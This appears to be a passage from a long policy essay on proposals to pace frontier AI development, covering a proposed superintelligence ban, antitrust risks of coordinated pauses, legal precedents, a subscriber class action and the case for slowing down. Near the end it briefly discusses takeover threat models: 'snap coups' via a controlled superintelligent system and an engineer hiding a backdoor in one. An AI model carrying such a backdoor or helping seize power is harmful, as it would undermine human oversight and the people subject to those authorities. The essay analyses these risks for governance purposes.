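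Another part of the bill has no compute threshold. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes a clause against any system with one of six "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even internally. Reason is a libertarian magazine and opposes the bill, but it makes the good point that the sponsors themselves said today's models can automate research and hack into computers. If a court agreed, the leading companies might have to withdraw their best products, which would push the frontier back instead of freezing it.

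The word "possess" would be especially hard on open-weight developers, because anyone who downloaded a capable model could be breaking the law. "Fund" would be hard on start-ups, which need outside investors more than the leaders do. Violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, and the criminal penalties cover recklessness as well as intent, so an investor might reasonably decline to back a young company whose next model could have a forbidden trait. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's outline from early September, also proposed a "corporate death penalty."

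New companies would still find it hard to enter the market after the pause. Companies that build or sell advanced AI would need a federal charter, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that they would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment. The leading companies could afford the staff for this more easily than new ones, provided they still had products to sell.

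Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. Democrats take over in January, but President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. Casar now wants a "skinny bill" that targets only recursive self-improvement, and told an interviewer that it might win some Republican support. Such a bill would mainly affect the companies furthest along in automating their research. It would not affect most start-ups if it defined self-improvement carefully. The September bill does not define it at all, as Reason points out.

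### The designs compared

No government or group of companies has tried most of these designs, so the table relies mainly on reasoning. "Evidence" marks cells backed by some real-world data, even if the data come from another industry.

| Design | Does the lag narrow? | Do the ranks freeze? | Does entry get harder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling | Yes, until followers reach it (reasoning) | Not under a compute ceiling, as Kimi K2.5 suggests (evidence); a tie under a capability ceiling (reasoning) | Hardly, below the ceiling (reasoning) |
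| Equal cap on everyone's progress | No, it lengthens in time (reasoning) | Yes (reasoning) | Yes, since newcomers may not speed up (reasoning) |
| Testing before release | Only if followers are exempt (reasoning) | Somewhat, if customers prefer big suppliers, as after the GDPR (evidence, loose comparison) | Yes, without exemptions, judging by apps after the GDPR (evidence, loose comparison) |
| Limit on AI-run research | Yes, and most when AI speeds up research most (reasoning) | No (reasoning) | Hardly, if it covers only frontier models (reasoning) |
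| Restriction on open weights | No, it probably lengthens (reasoning) | Yes, near the top (reasoning) | Yes, for companies that build on open models (reasoning) |

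## When an agreement to slow down breaks antitrust law

A government could impose any of these designs by law without creating an antitrust problem. If companies agreed on the same design among themselves, they might be breaking the law, and their customers could sue them for three times their losses. A court would give little weight to whether the agreement made the world safer.

The main US rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would cover almost any business contract, so the Supreme Court has long read it as prohibiting only unreasonable restraints. To win a case against AI companies, a plaintiff would have to prove that:

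1. two or more separate companies made an agreement;
2. the agreement unreasonably restrains competition; and
3. it affects trade between US states or with other countries.

The effect on trade would be hard to dispute for a product that people buy all over the world. Customers who want damages must also show that the agreement cost them money.

### What counts as an agreement

Companies can make an illegal agreement without signing anything. But Section 1 does not stop them from separately making the same decision, even if each watches the others and expects them to follow. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a judge must dismiss a complaint that describes only parallel behavior, without facts that make an actual agreement plausible.

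A court can infer an agreement among competitors from their response to an open invitation. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a chain of movie theaters sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients. He demanded that they make cheaper theaters charge a minimum ticket price. The government had no direct evidence that the distributors had discussed the demand with each other. The Supreme Court still found a conspiracy, because each distributor knew that the plan involved the others and went along with it.

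### Automatic illegality and the rule of reason

Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal *per se*, meaning automatically and regardless of the reasons for them. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output. The Justice Department can also prosecute such agreements as crimes.

Courts examine most other agreements more fully, under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can then point to a benefit for competition, such as a better product. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

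Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could see a coordinated pause as an output restriction, because rival companies would be promising each other not to build or sell new models. The pause would then be automatically illegal. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that courts may decline to apply this automatic rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement, or when a product could not exist without some agreement among competitors. College football is an example of the second exception, since teams must agree on the rules of the game. The first exception might cover a safety pause because the arrangement is unfamiliar, but the second probably would not, because AI companies have been selling models for years without a pause agreement.

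### Why companies may lobby together

Competitors may ask the government for a law, even one that would hurt their rivals. The Supreme Court established this in a 1961 case about railroads that had campaigned for laws against truckers. The protection covers publicity campaigns as well as meetings with officials, but not sham petitions that a company uses only to harass a competitor.

The protection for lobbying is much weaker when the target is a private body. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit packed a meeting of a private standards association to keep plastic conduit out of its electrical code. Many governments routinely adopted that code, but the Court refused to treat the association as a government. The AI companies should therefore be careful with the industry-funded standards body that Hassabis has proposed. Asking Congress to create one is protected, but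 using it to keep out a rival probably would not be.

### Three cases

#### One lab slows down alone

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period and its delayed training run involve no agreement, so Section 1 does not apply. Section 1 still would not apply if OpenAI noticed the delay and independently decided to copy it.

Anthropic's June offer to slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same could pose a legal risk even though nobody has accepted it and there is therefore no agreement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against unfair methods of competition, and it has used this power against companies that invited a rival to collude. In 2006 it brought a case against Valassis, which printed coupon inserts for newspapers, and Valassis settled. On a public call with investors, Valassis had offered to stop competing for its only rival's customers if the rival left Valassis's customers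 alone, and had threatened to resume the price war otherwise.

Anthropic's offer was conditional in the same way. But it concerned safety rather than prices, and it depended on verification systems that did not exist, so a case against it would be much harder to bring.

#### Employees sign a public statement

*Pacing the Frontier* is very unlikely to break Section 1, even though several of the employees who signed it in July run companies or their research departments. The signatories promised nothing about how fast their own companies would go, and they addressed their request to the US government, so the protection for lobbying covers it.

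If the same executives had signed a promise to limit training, their job titles would matter a lot, because a company acts through its executives. Courts can sometimes consider lobbying as evidence of motive, so a plaintiff might cite the July statement to explain why the companies later wanted to act together. The plaintiff could not win damages for the statement itself.

#### Labs agree on a rate of progress

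Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed that none of them would improve its best model by more than 7 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This would clearly be an agreement, and it would limit how good their products could be. A plaintiff would call it an output restriction and ask the court to treat it as automatically illegal. The companies would ask for the rule of reason, because no court has seen an agreement like it.

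The companies might win that point and still lose the case. Pacing is defined as progress slower than competition would produce, which would help the plaintiff show harm. The companies would then have to show a benefit to competition. Preventing a catastrophe benefits the public, but they would need a narrower argument, perhaps that businesses will buy more AI if they trust it. The plaintiff could reply that shared safety tests would build the same trust while letting each company move as fast as it could pass them.

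An equal cap protects the leaders most directly, but it is also the hardest design to defend as a private agreement. Antitrust law therefore gives companies a reason to choose a design that entrenches the leaders less. If Congress enacted the cap, antitrust law would not help challengers in this way.

### The closest precedents

#### *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978)

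The society's code of ethics prohibited members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that competitive bidding would tempt engineers to do cheap, careless work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, calling it a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's basic policy. The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition benefited buyers, including by improving the safety of what they bought, and it would not reopen the question for one industry. It added that an exception for potentially dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

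*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is the biggest legal obstacle to a private slowdown. The argument that competition makes AI companies careless is very close to the one the engineers made and lost. The Court rejected that type of justification, whatever the evidence for it, so relying on it would be a problem even under the rule of reason.

Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient about AI because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. The difference in scale is real, but the second distinction is less convincing, because a badly designed bridge also kills people who never hired an engineer. The companies' better argument is probably that their agreement targets the danger directly. The engineers banned price competition in the hope that safety would follow, while a rule against releasing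 models that help people make biological weapons leaves the companies competing on everything else.

#### The carmakers' consent decree of 1969

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to hold back the development and installation of pollution controls. They had presented their work as a joint research program, under which they shared patents. According to the government, they had also agreed that no company would install a new device before a date they had set together.

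The companies settled that autumn without admitting wrongdoing. In the consent decree, a settlement that a court approves and can enforce, they promised not to conspire to delay pollution controls and to let others use certain patents free of charge. Because the government never proved its allegations at trial, the case did not establish a rule that other courts must follow. But it shows that the government can treat an agreement to delay technology as a harm to competition, even if the companies never discuss prices.

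The comparison with AI is imperfect because the carmakers allegedly delayed a safety technology, while pacing would delay capabilities so that safety work could catch up. The case is more relevant as a warning about joint safety work, since labs that develop safeguards together might also agree, perhaps tacitly, that none of them will be the first to adopt an expensive one.

#### The European Commission's car emissions decision of 2021

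The European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total. Daimler had also taken part, but avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. Engineers from the companies met regularly from 2009 to 2014 to discuss a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. They agreed on AdBlue tank sizes and how far a car should go between refills. Each company therefore knew that the others would not try to clean exhaust much better than the law required.

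This was the Commission's first cartel decision based solely on restricting technical development. The companies admitted their part, so the decision is a firmer precedent than the American decree. It also applies quite directly to AI, because the EU treaty specifically lists agreements that "limit or control" technical development among those it prohibits. A private agreement to cap the capabilities of new models fits that wording well.

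The Commission also found that meeting the legal standard did not excuse the carmakers for agreeing not to exceed it, so AI labs should set any common safety standard as a minimum that each remains free to exceed. It told the carmakers that some of their cooperation was acceptable, including a standard filler neck for AdBlue tanks. The nearest equivalent for AI labs would be common methods for testing models.

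Unlike the Sherman Act, the treaty explicitly allows a restrictive agreement that promotes technical progress and gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, provided that the restrictions are indispensable and do not eliminate competition. The labs could at least try to argue that a slowdown meets these conditions because it would make models safer. They would have the most trouble showing that an agreement among all the leaders does not eliminate competition.

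### How to design a pause that is legal

Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined the conflict in 2021, mainly under European law. They concluded that several proposals for cooperation among AI developers could raise serious competition problems, but that careful design could reduce them. One of these was OpenAI's promise that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. Felstead makes the same point under US law. OpenAI can stop competing on its own, but it can hardly help a rival without the rival's consent, and with that consent the arrangement would be an agreement.

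*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett from the Centre for the Governance of AI, set out the most detailed scheme for a pause. Developers would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and deploying it, and stop work on similar models. Other developers would learn of the failure and pause similar work. Everyone could resume once the danger was understood and the safeguards were good enough.

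Unlike the pause in the 2023 letter, this one starts only after a test finds a specific danger. That makes it easier to justify, but the legal risk depends mostly on who commits to what:

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Little |
| Pausing agreement | The labs sign a contract, with penalties for breaking it | Considerable; possibly illegal automatically |
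| Mutual auditor | Each lab signs separately with one auditor, who tells all of them to pause if any model fails | In between, with some argument for the rule of reason |
| Pausing requirement | A law requires labs to test and pause | None |

Alaga and Schuett thought the mutual auditor came closest to being both useful and realistic. They also thought separate contracts with a third party would avoid the antitrust problem, though they said they were not antitrust experts. Felstead is more doubtful, because one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work. He is probably right, since Apple signed separate e-book contracts with five publishers and a federal appeals court still held in 2015 that it had organized a conspiracy among the publishers.

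Alaga and Schuett also advised labs to commit to pausing independently, without discussing it, and to avoid mentioning plans to pause when warning each other about a dangerous capability. This lowers the legal risk, but it removes much of the reassurance labs need to slow down together. Promises, checks and penalties would make each lab more confident that the others will slow down, but Felstead points out that a plaintiff would also use them to prove an agreement.

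Embedded evaluators offer a partial way around this problem. If Anthropic and OpenAI each let evaluators publish their findings, each can learn whether the other has slowed down without promising anything in return. The companies would still have to avoid using the evaluators to pass each other messages or commercial secrets.

### The dispute over a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that it would help if the US government mediated, or at least enabled, safety discussions between labs. He said the government would not have to take part, but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". According to Huamani, Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it needed "to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to begin building confidence in its safety.

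These positions are compatible. A company doesn't need an exemption to let in evaluators, publish its tests or hold back its own models, and Felstead thinks most joint safety research would probably survive a legal challenge. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models. Amodei's request matters for conversations about how fast both companies should go, which are far riskier.

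By October, the request sounded as if it went well beyond permission to talk. Law360 was describing a "broad exemption" that would let companies pursue a coordinated slowdown. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that the FTC's chair, Ferguson, had already questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both safety rules and an exemption. A company could consistently want both, since it might want an exemption until a law arrives. But once it had the exemption, it would have less reason to push for the law.

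Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, refused to support an antitrust exemption, and David Sacks had already rejected one. *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’* (Mark, 2026) reported that two Senate Republicans spoke out against the idea on 15 September. But Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had co-sponsored a bill in July that would create an exemption, and *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had at one point secured a narrow one in the annual defense bill.

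Hanley and Rao, who called the request a ruse, wanted the companies to structure their safety talks so that they would not need an exemption. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, written by people who helped develop the July bill, makes the opposite case. It cites testimony by Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, a safety group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He said antitrust concerns had kept the forum's members from even discussing how to counter distillation by Chinese companies.

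This is fairly good evidence that the law discourages some cooperation, since all three companies want to stop distillation and would gain from working together. It is weaker evidence that the law discourages a slowdown, because companies also have commercial reasons to avoid slowing down and can use antitrust law as a respectable excuse.

### The class action

Four people who pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. Huamani reported that they place most of the alleged coordination on 12 September, the day of Amodei's essay and his rivals' endorsements. *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement* (Eastman, 2026) reports that they also allege the coordination began to take shape months earlier.

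Their theory of harm is that subscribers pay for a service that keeps getting better, so an agreement to improve it more slowly gives them less for their money. If the agreement made a $20 monthly subscription worth 5% less for six months, each subscriber would lose $6. For every million subscribers, the loss would be $6 million, which the court would triple to $18 million. Any one of the companies could have to pay the whole amount.

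The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI could kill everyone if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption. That limit is sensible because the companies would have a strong defense if the suit attacked their lobbying.

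The plaintiffs' main difficulty will be proving an agreement. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the alleged offense as publicly agreeing to slow down. The *Interstate Circuit* case helps the plaintiffs, because Amodei openly invited his rivals to act together and they said yes the same day. But the film distributors in that case carried out a specific demand, while Amodei's rivals endorsed a general plan with no agreed rate, start date or penalty. Much of the plan also called for government action. A judge could reasonably read the rivals' posts as support for a policy rather than an agreement to slow down.

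The companies' later conduct may matter more. The plaintiffs could present OpenAI's and Anthropic's training delays as a result of the agreement. OpenAI has a good answer, since its delay followed a security breach. Anthropic had no such incident, so it would have to show that it decided on its own to delay training.

Even if the plaintiffs prove an agreement, they must also show which better models they would have received, and when. That is hard because Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and it set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index. No ruling appears to have been reported by early December, so the claims remain allegations.

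### The ways out

Executives can reduce the legal risk in several ways, and much depends on whom each one stops from suing:

| Way out | Does it stop federal agencies? | Does it stop private lawsuits? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Usually, while the policy lasts | No | Agencies have asked for comments on new guidelines |
| Business review letter | Usually, for the plan described | No | No lab had asked for one by late 2025 |
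| Statutory exemption | Yes, within its terms | Yes, if the companies prove their defense | Bill introduced in July 2026 |
| Government mandate | Yes | Yes | No federal law requires a slowdown |

#### Guidance and review letters

The Justice Department and the FTC published general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. The guidelines would not have helped the leading labs much. They offered a safe harbor to companies with no more than 20% of a market between them, or to joint research when at least three independent rivals were doing similar work. The agencies could issue new guidelines that specify which safety agreements they would judge under the rule of reason.

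Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on a specific plan. The department may answer that it has no present intention to sue, that it would sue, or that it declines to say, and it can change its position later. Answers often take months, so the process works poorly for a newly discovered danger but is acceptable for a planned program such as shared testing.

Most of the anonymous antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance or review letters. One objected to agencies weighing safety against competition at all, citing *Professional Engineers*. Another warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

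Neither kind of reassurance would have prevented the September class action. A "waiver" from the executive branch alone would not have prevented it either, because it cannot cancel a customer's right to sue. Private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can sue even when the Justice Department decides not to.

#### A statutory exemption

Congress could remove that risk. It has already relaxed the rules for joint research through the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees that courts will judge such work under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. But the act excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of products, so Felstead thinks it may not cover a pause. He suggests amending it to allow pauses that are temporary, transparent and tied to a specific risk.

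The July bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), goes further and would let companies agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI to reduce certain security risks. These include help with biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that improves itself in a way that makes such dangers substantially more likely. The announcement from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), mentions distillation in its headline, but the clause on delays would matter more to the pacing debate.

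The companies would have to notify the Justice Department before they started, naming the risk and the scope of the restriction, but they would not need its approval. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that reducing the risk was their exclusive purpose, apart from an "insubstantial part". That could be difficult if postponing a training run also saved them billions of dollars. A general agreement to progress at half speed would be harder to fit within the bill than a pause in response to a failed safety test.

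The bill protects competitors less than an earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The June version would have had companies notify the FTC as well as the Justice Department, and either agency could have asked a court to stop conduct it considered unreasonably anticompetitive. The July text leaves out the FTC. Once companies have proved their defense, the Justice Department can stop them only by showing that their agreement is likely to increase the security risks overall. A sincere pause could therefore continue even if it badly hurt a start-up.

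The notices would also be secret, so a start-up might not learn that the leading companies had agreed to limit what they sold to it. That would make private lawsuits a much weaker safeguard. Publishing a short summary of each agreement, without the dangerous technical details, would fix much of this.

Just Security compares the bill to the law on sharing information about cyberattacks. The agencies issued reassuring guidance in April 2014, but companies remained nervous, and Congress passed an exemption in December 2015. The 2015 law is a good precedent for letting labs warn each other about attacks, but a much weaker one for letting them delay products, because it protected companies that shared information and helped each other and did not authorize them to hold back what they sold.

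#### A government mandate

If a law required every frontier developer to stop at a certain threshold, a company that obeyed would not be conspiring with anyone. Felstead calls action by Congress the cleanest solution, though also the least likely in the near term. The state legislators who called on labs in September to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" could not protect the labs merely by asking. A state can shield a private agreement from federal antitrust law only if it clearly adopts the restriction as its own policy and actively supervises it.

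A mandate also works better across borders. An American exemption would not bind the European Commission, which could still fine the labs for a private agreement that affected European customers. If each lab were obeying an American law instead, the Commission would have no agreement to punish. The companies can also lobby for such a law together, in public, without first getting an exemption.

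## What a harm to competition does to the safety argument

An antitrust court can find an agreement illegal without deciding whether it would have prevented a disaster. A government that is choosing whether to slow AI development has to consider both. Suppose the critics are right that a slowdown would harm competition. Whether that defeats the case for slowing down depends on which of four objections they have in mind:

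| The harm as | The argument | Its weakest premise |
|---|---|---|
| A cost | A slowdown makes AI more expensive and delays its benefits. Those losses outweigh the added safety, so it isn't worth it. | The losses outweigh the added safety. |
| Evidence of motive | The companies calling for a slowdown would profit from it. Companies exaggerate dangers that pay, so this danger is probably exaggerated. | A warning that pays is probably exaggerated. |
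| A new danger | A slowdown changes who is at the frontier. That change creates more danger than the slowdown removes, so everyone is less safe. | The new danger is larger than the danger removed. |
| A lost protection | Companies compete to be safe. A slowdown weakens competition, so it weakens safety. | Customers reward the kind of safety that prevents catastrophes. |

### The cost of a slowdown

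Suppose a slowdown cuts the chance of a catastrophe by 1 percentage point but also lets followers reach the frontier, which adds back 0.4 points. The net cut is 0.6 points. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, the slowdown saves 48 million lives in expectation (0.6% of 8 billion).

Higher prices hardly affect this result. If a billion users each paid $5 more a month for a year, they would lose $60 billion, or $1,250 for each life saved. Delayed benefits matter much more. Amodei, whose father died of a disease a few years before a cure arrived, believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. Suppose the slowdown holds up enough treatments to cost 10 million lives. It still comes out 38 million ahead, but that lead disappears quickly if the slowdown does less for safety:

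| Scenario | Cut in risk (points) | Added back by followers | Net cut | Lives saved, after 10 million lost to delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 38 million |
| The slowdown helps half as much | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −2 million |
| The slowdown helps even less | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −18 million |
| AI is less dangerous all round | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 4.4 million |

The conclusion depends on how much the slowdown reduces the risk. If it cuts the risk by 0.3 points and followers still add back 0.4, a catastrophe becomes more likely overall. The slowdown then fails on safety alone, without counting higher prices or delayed cures against it.

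The reason for the lower estimate also matters. If the benefit is small because developers would waste the extra time, additional developers at the frontier are as dangerous as before. But if it is small because AI is less dangerous than people feared, those developers are less dangerous too. The last row of the table cuts both figures by the same proportion, and the slowdown is still worth it.

People disagree widely about the size of the benefit. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers. Over half of them saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. If the risk is 10% and an extra year or two would halve it, the cut is 5 percentage points, and the 0.4 points that followers add back make little difference. For someone who puts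 the whole risk at 0.3%, the cut can be at most 0.3 points. The harm to competition therefore changes the conclusion mainly for people whose estimates fall between these two.

The severity of the catastrophe also matters. If it would kill 1% of humanity, the original slowdown saves only 480,000 lives in expectation, far fewer than the 10 million lost through delay. The argument that delay loses lives is strong against a slowdown meant to prevent ordinary accidents, but much weaker if extinction is a real possibility.

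### What motives can and cannot prove

An AI company that warns about AI may profit from the warning, as a roofer profits from finding a leak. A homeowner can look at the ceiling to see whether the leak exists, and have someone else check the repair to avoid being cheated. It makes sense to take the same precautions with the company's warning, by examining the evidence for the danger and having someone else check the proposed remedy.

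Alexander makes a strong case that the companies did not invent the danger. Most of the researchers in the survey were academics with no company affiliation. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of deep learning, left Google in 2023 to warn people full-time. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares when he left Anthropic in September. In 2013, before he had a job in technology, Amodei was discussing whether superintelligence might destroy humanity, and in 2017 he worried publicly that an arms race would make developers neglect safety.

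This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the warnings are a sales technique, but Dave Karpf wrote in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026) that they were more than marketing hype and that the insiders believed them. He added that their belief was no reason for the rest of us to share it, because practically the whole AI safety community also belongs to the Rationalist community, an online movement devoted to clear reasoning. People who share assumptions can all be sincerely wrong. That is a fair caution about Coxon and his colleagues, though shared assumptions seem less likely to explain the answers of 1,580 conference researchers.

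Karpf's main argument in "Who Should Pace the Frontier?" is about who polices the rules. Karpf accepts that Amodei has a conscience, but thinks commercial ambition comes first at Anthropic and that the company would revise its proposals if they got in the way. Alexander, who was not replying to Karpf, supplies some evidence for this from OpenAI, where Amodei's sincerity did not determine what the company did. He quotes the New Yorker's account of Page Hedley, whom Amodei hired in 2017 to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested that a coalition of labs might avert an arms race. He recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept coming back to "How do we win?"

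Embedded evaluators are Karpf's best example. Amodei compared them to bank supervisors, but Karpf points out that supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He thinks voluntary evaluators would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books while earning large fees from the company. He also asks who would pay them. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator with the same skills who earned $80,000 would eventually apply to work there, and might hesitate to write a damning report first.

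Amodei's November plan partly addresses this, because the law would require evaluators and a company could no longer dismiss them. The law would still need to specify who pays them. An agency could charge the labs a levy, hire the evaluators itself and bar them from working for a lab they had recently inspected. That would make evaluation more expensive, but a lab could no longer choose a lenient evaluator or reward one with a job.

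Karpf would rather rely on penalties. In *Okay, But *Who* Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that companies would slow themselves down if the government held them liable whenever their products hacked websites, and enforced this strictly. Liability would give them a strong reason to prevent another Hugging Face attack, but it would do less to prevent a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

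He goes too far in claiming that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic. The waiting period that Amodei proposed ten weeks later would fall hardest on whichever company had the best model. Lawfare also notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked lawmakers to exempt small companies that are not at the frontier. If his proposals are an attempt at regulatory capture, the attempt is going badly, since Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found that they were poorly received outside Anthropic.

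Karpf also complains, correctly, that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. But OpenAI delayed its own, citing safety work, and Karpf still trusts Altman less than Amodei. So a company's sacrifices are useful evidence, but they are a poor way to judge its chief executive's conscience.

Jake Gold, a software engineer, suggested a more demanding test on the day Amodei published his September essay. In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026) asked him to support a law requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. This would cost Anthropic a lot of money, and Gold thinks it would actually slow AI development. But if Amodei refused, nobody could tell whether he was protecting revenue or trying to keep dangerous models out of reach. A better test is a rule that would cost Anthropic money and that even its critics think would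 make AI safer, such as heavy fines.

Opponents of safety rules have interests too. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups have been promoting the story that AI safety is a paid influence campaign. He acknowledges that well-funded groups also promote warnings about AI. If profiting from a claim were enough to discredit it, both sides would be discredited without anyone learning whether AI is dangerous.

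Motive should matter more when only the companies can check a claim. Outsiders can examine a released model, but they mostly have to take a lab's word for how much its unreleased model speeds up research. They should be more skeptical of such claims until an independent evaluator has seen the data.

### More developers, or more power for a few

A slowdown could create new dangers, depending on how it affects competition. It could let followers catch up, so that more developers can build dangerous models, or it could entrench the leaders, so that fewer can but those few have more power.

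Suppose developer *i* has a chance *p* of causing a disaster in a given year, independently of the others. With *n* developers at the frontier, the chance of at least one disaster is:

$$P = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)$$

If three developers each pose a 1% risk, the total risk is about 3%. Three more developers who are less careful, at 2% each, raise the total to almost 9%. The increase is smaller if all of them would make the same mistake.

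There is some evidence that followers are less careful. In *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (2025), the Future of Life Institute described a growing gap between three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind) and a group of stragglers that included xAI, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Part of the gap came from limited disclosure, so some of the stragglers may be more careful than they appear.

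#### The careful leader's margin

When rivals catch up, a careful leader also loses time it might need later. Alexander's first choice is a global pause, but he wants to keep a fallback he calls "plan C". As Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) describes it, companies that care about alignment would widen their lead as much as they can. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they would pause together and put all their effort into making one system safe, then release it at the last moment before a less careful rival catches up.

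Under this plan, the careful companies' lead limits how long they can pause. If they are seven months ahead and an early slowdown uses up four, they have three left for the final pause. The early slowdown would give them four months of safety work sooner, but with weaker models to study. Amodei thought a pause in 2023 made little sense for a similar reason. Anyone who accepts his argument should worry about using up the lead too soon.

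Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks plan C is much the same as an openly nationalist plan to dominate everyone else. In both, people who believe they are the good guys race ahead to gain the power to do good. He asks what would happen if everyone behaved this way. Every developer can think of itself as the careful one, so everyone would race. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, objects more directly that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should probably stop.

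Buterin's objection shows that a developer's opinion of itself is very weak evidence that it is careful, though some developers may still be more careful than others. Plan C depends on an outsider confirming that the leader deserves its lead, and the outside assessments so far are not encouraging.

#### Concentrated power

Entrenching a few labs makes oversight easier. An agency with 60 evaluators could put 20 in each of three labs, but only five in each of twelve. It would also be much easier for three labs to agree on a slowdown than for twelve.

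But when those labs make mistakes, more people suffer the consequences. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. Having fewer developers may therefore make accidents rarer but more severe, because a fault in one company's model could cause failures at many of its customers at once.

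The people who control the models could also misuse them deliberately. Someone who wants to seize a country normally needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse. If AI systems did those jobs and obeyed one person, far fewer people could refuse. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes possible "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligent system subverts the existing authorities. An engineer might do this by hiding a backdoor in the system. The paper quotes a warning from Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar that the necessary capabilities could end up with a few company executives or government officials.

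*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) connects this danger to regulation. It suggests that leading countries or companies could make a temporary advantage permanent, for example by filing huge numbers of patents or shaping national and international rules to secure their power. This is the entrenchment argument, but the stakes are much higher than subscription prices. Amodei has the same worry about his own industry. In January, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments and warned that they could use their products to brainwash their users.

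Some of the evidence offered for this danger is about wealth and has little bearing on coups. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gathered the judgments of 272 experts and includes the centralization of power among its risks. One of the experts pointed to the share of the S&P 500 index that belongs to its ten largest companies, most of them now involved in AI. That share is good evidence of economic concentration, but shareholders cannot give orders to the companies' AI systems.

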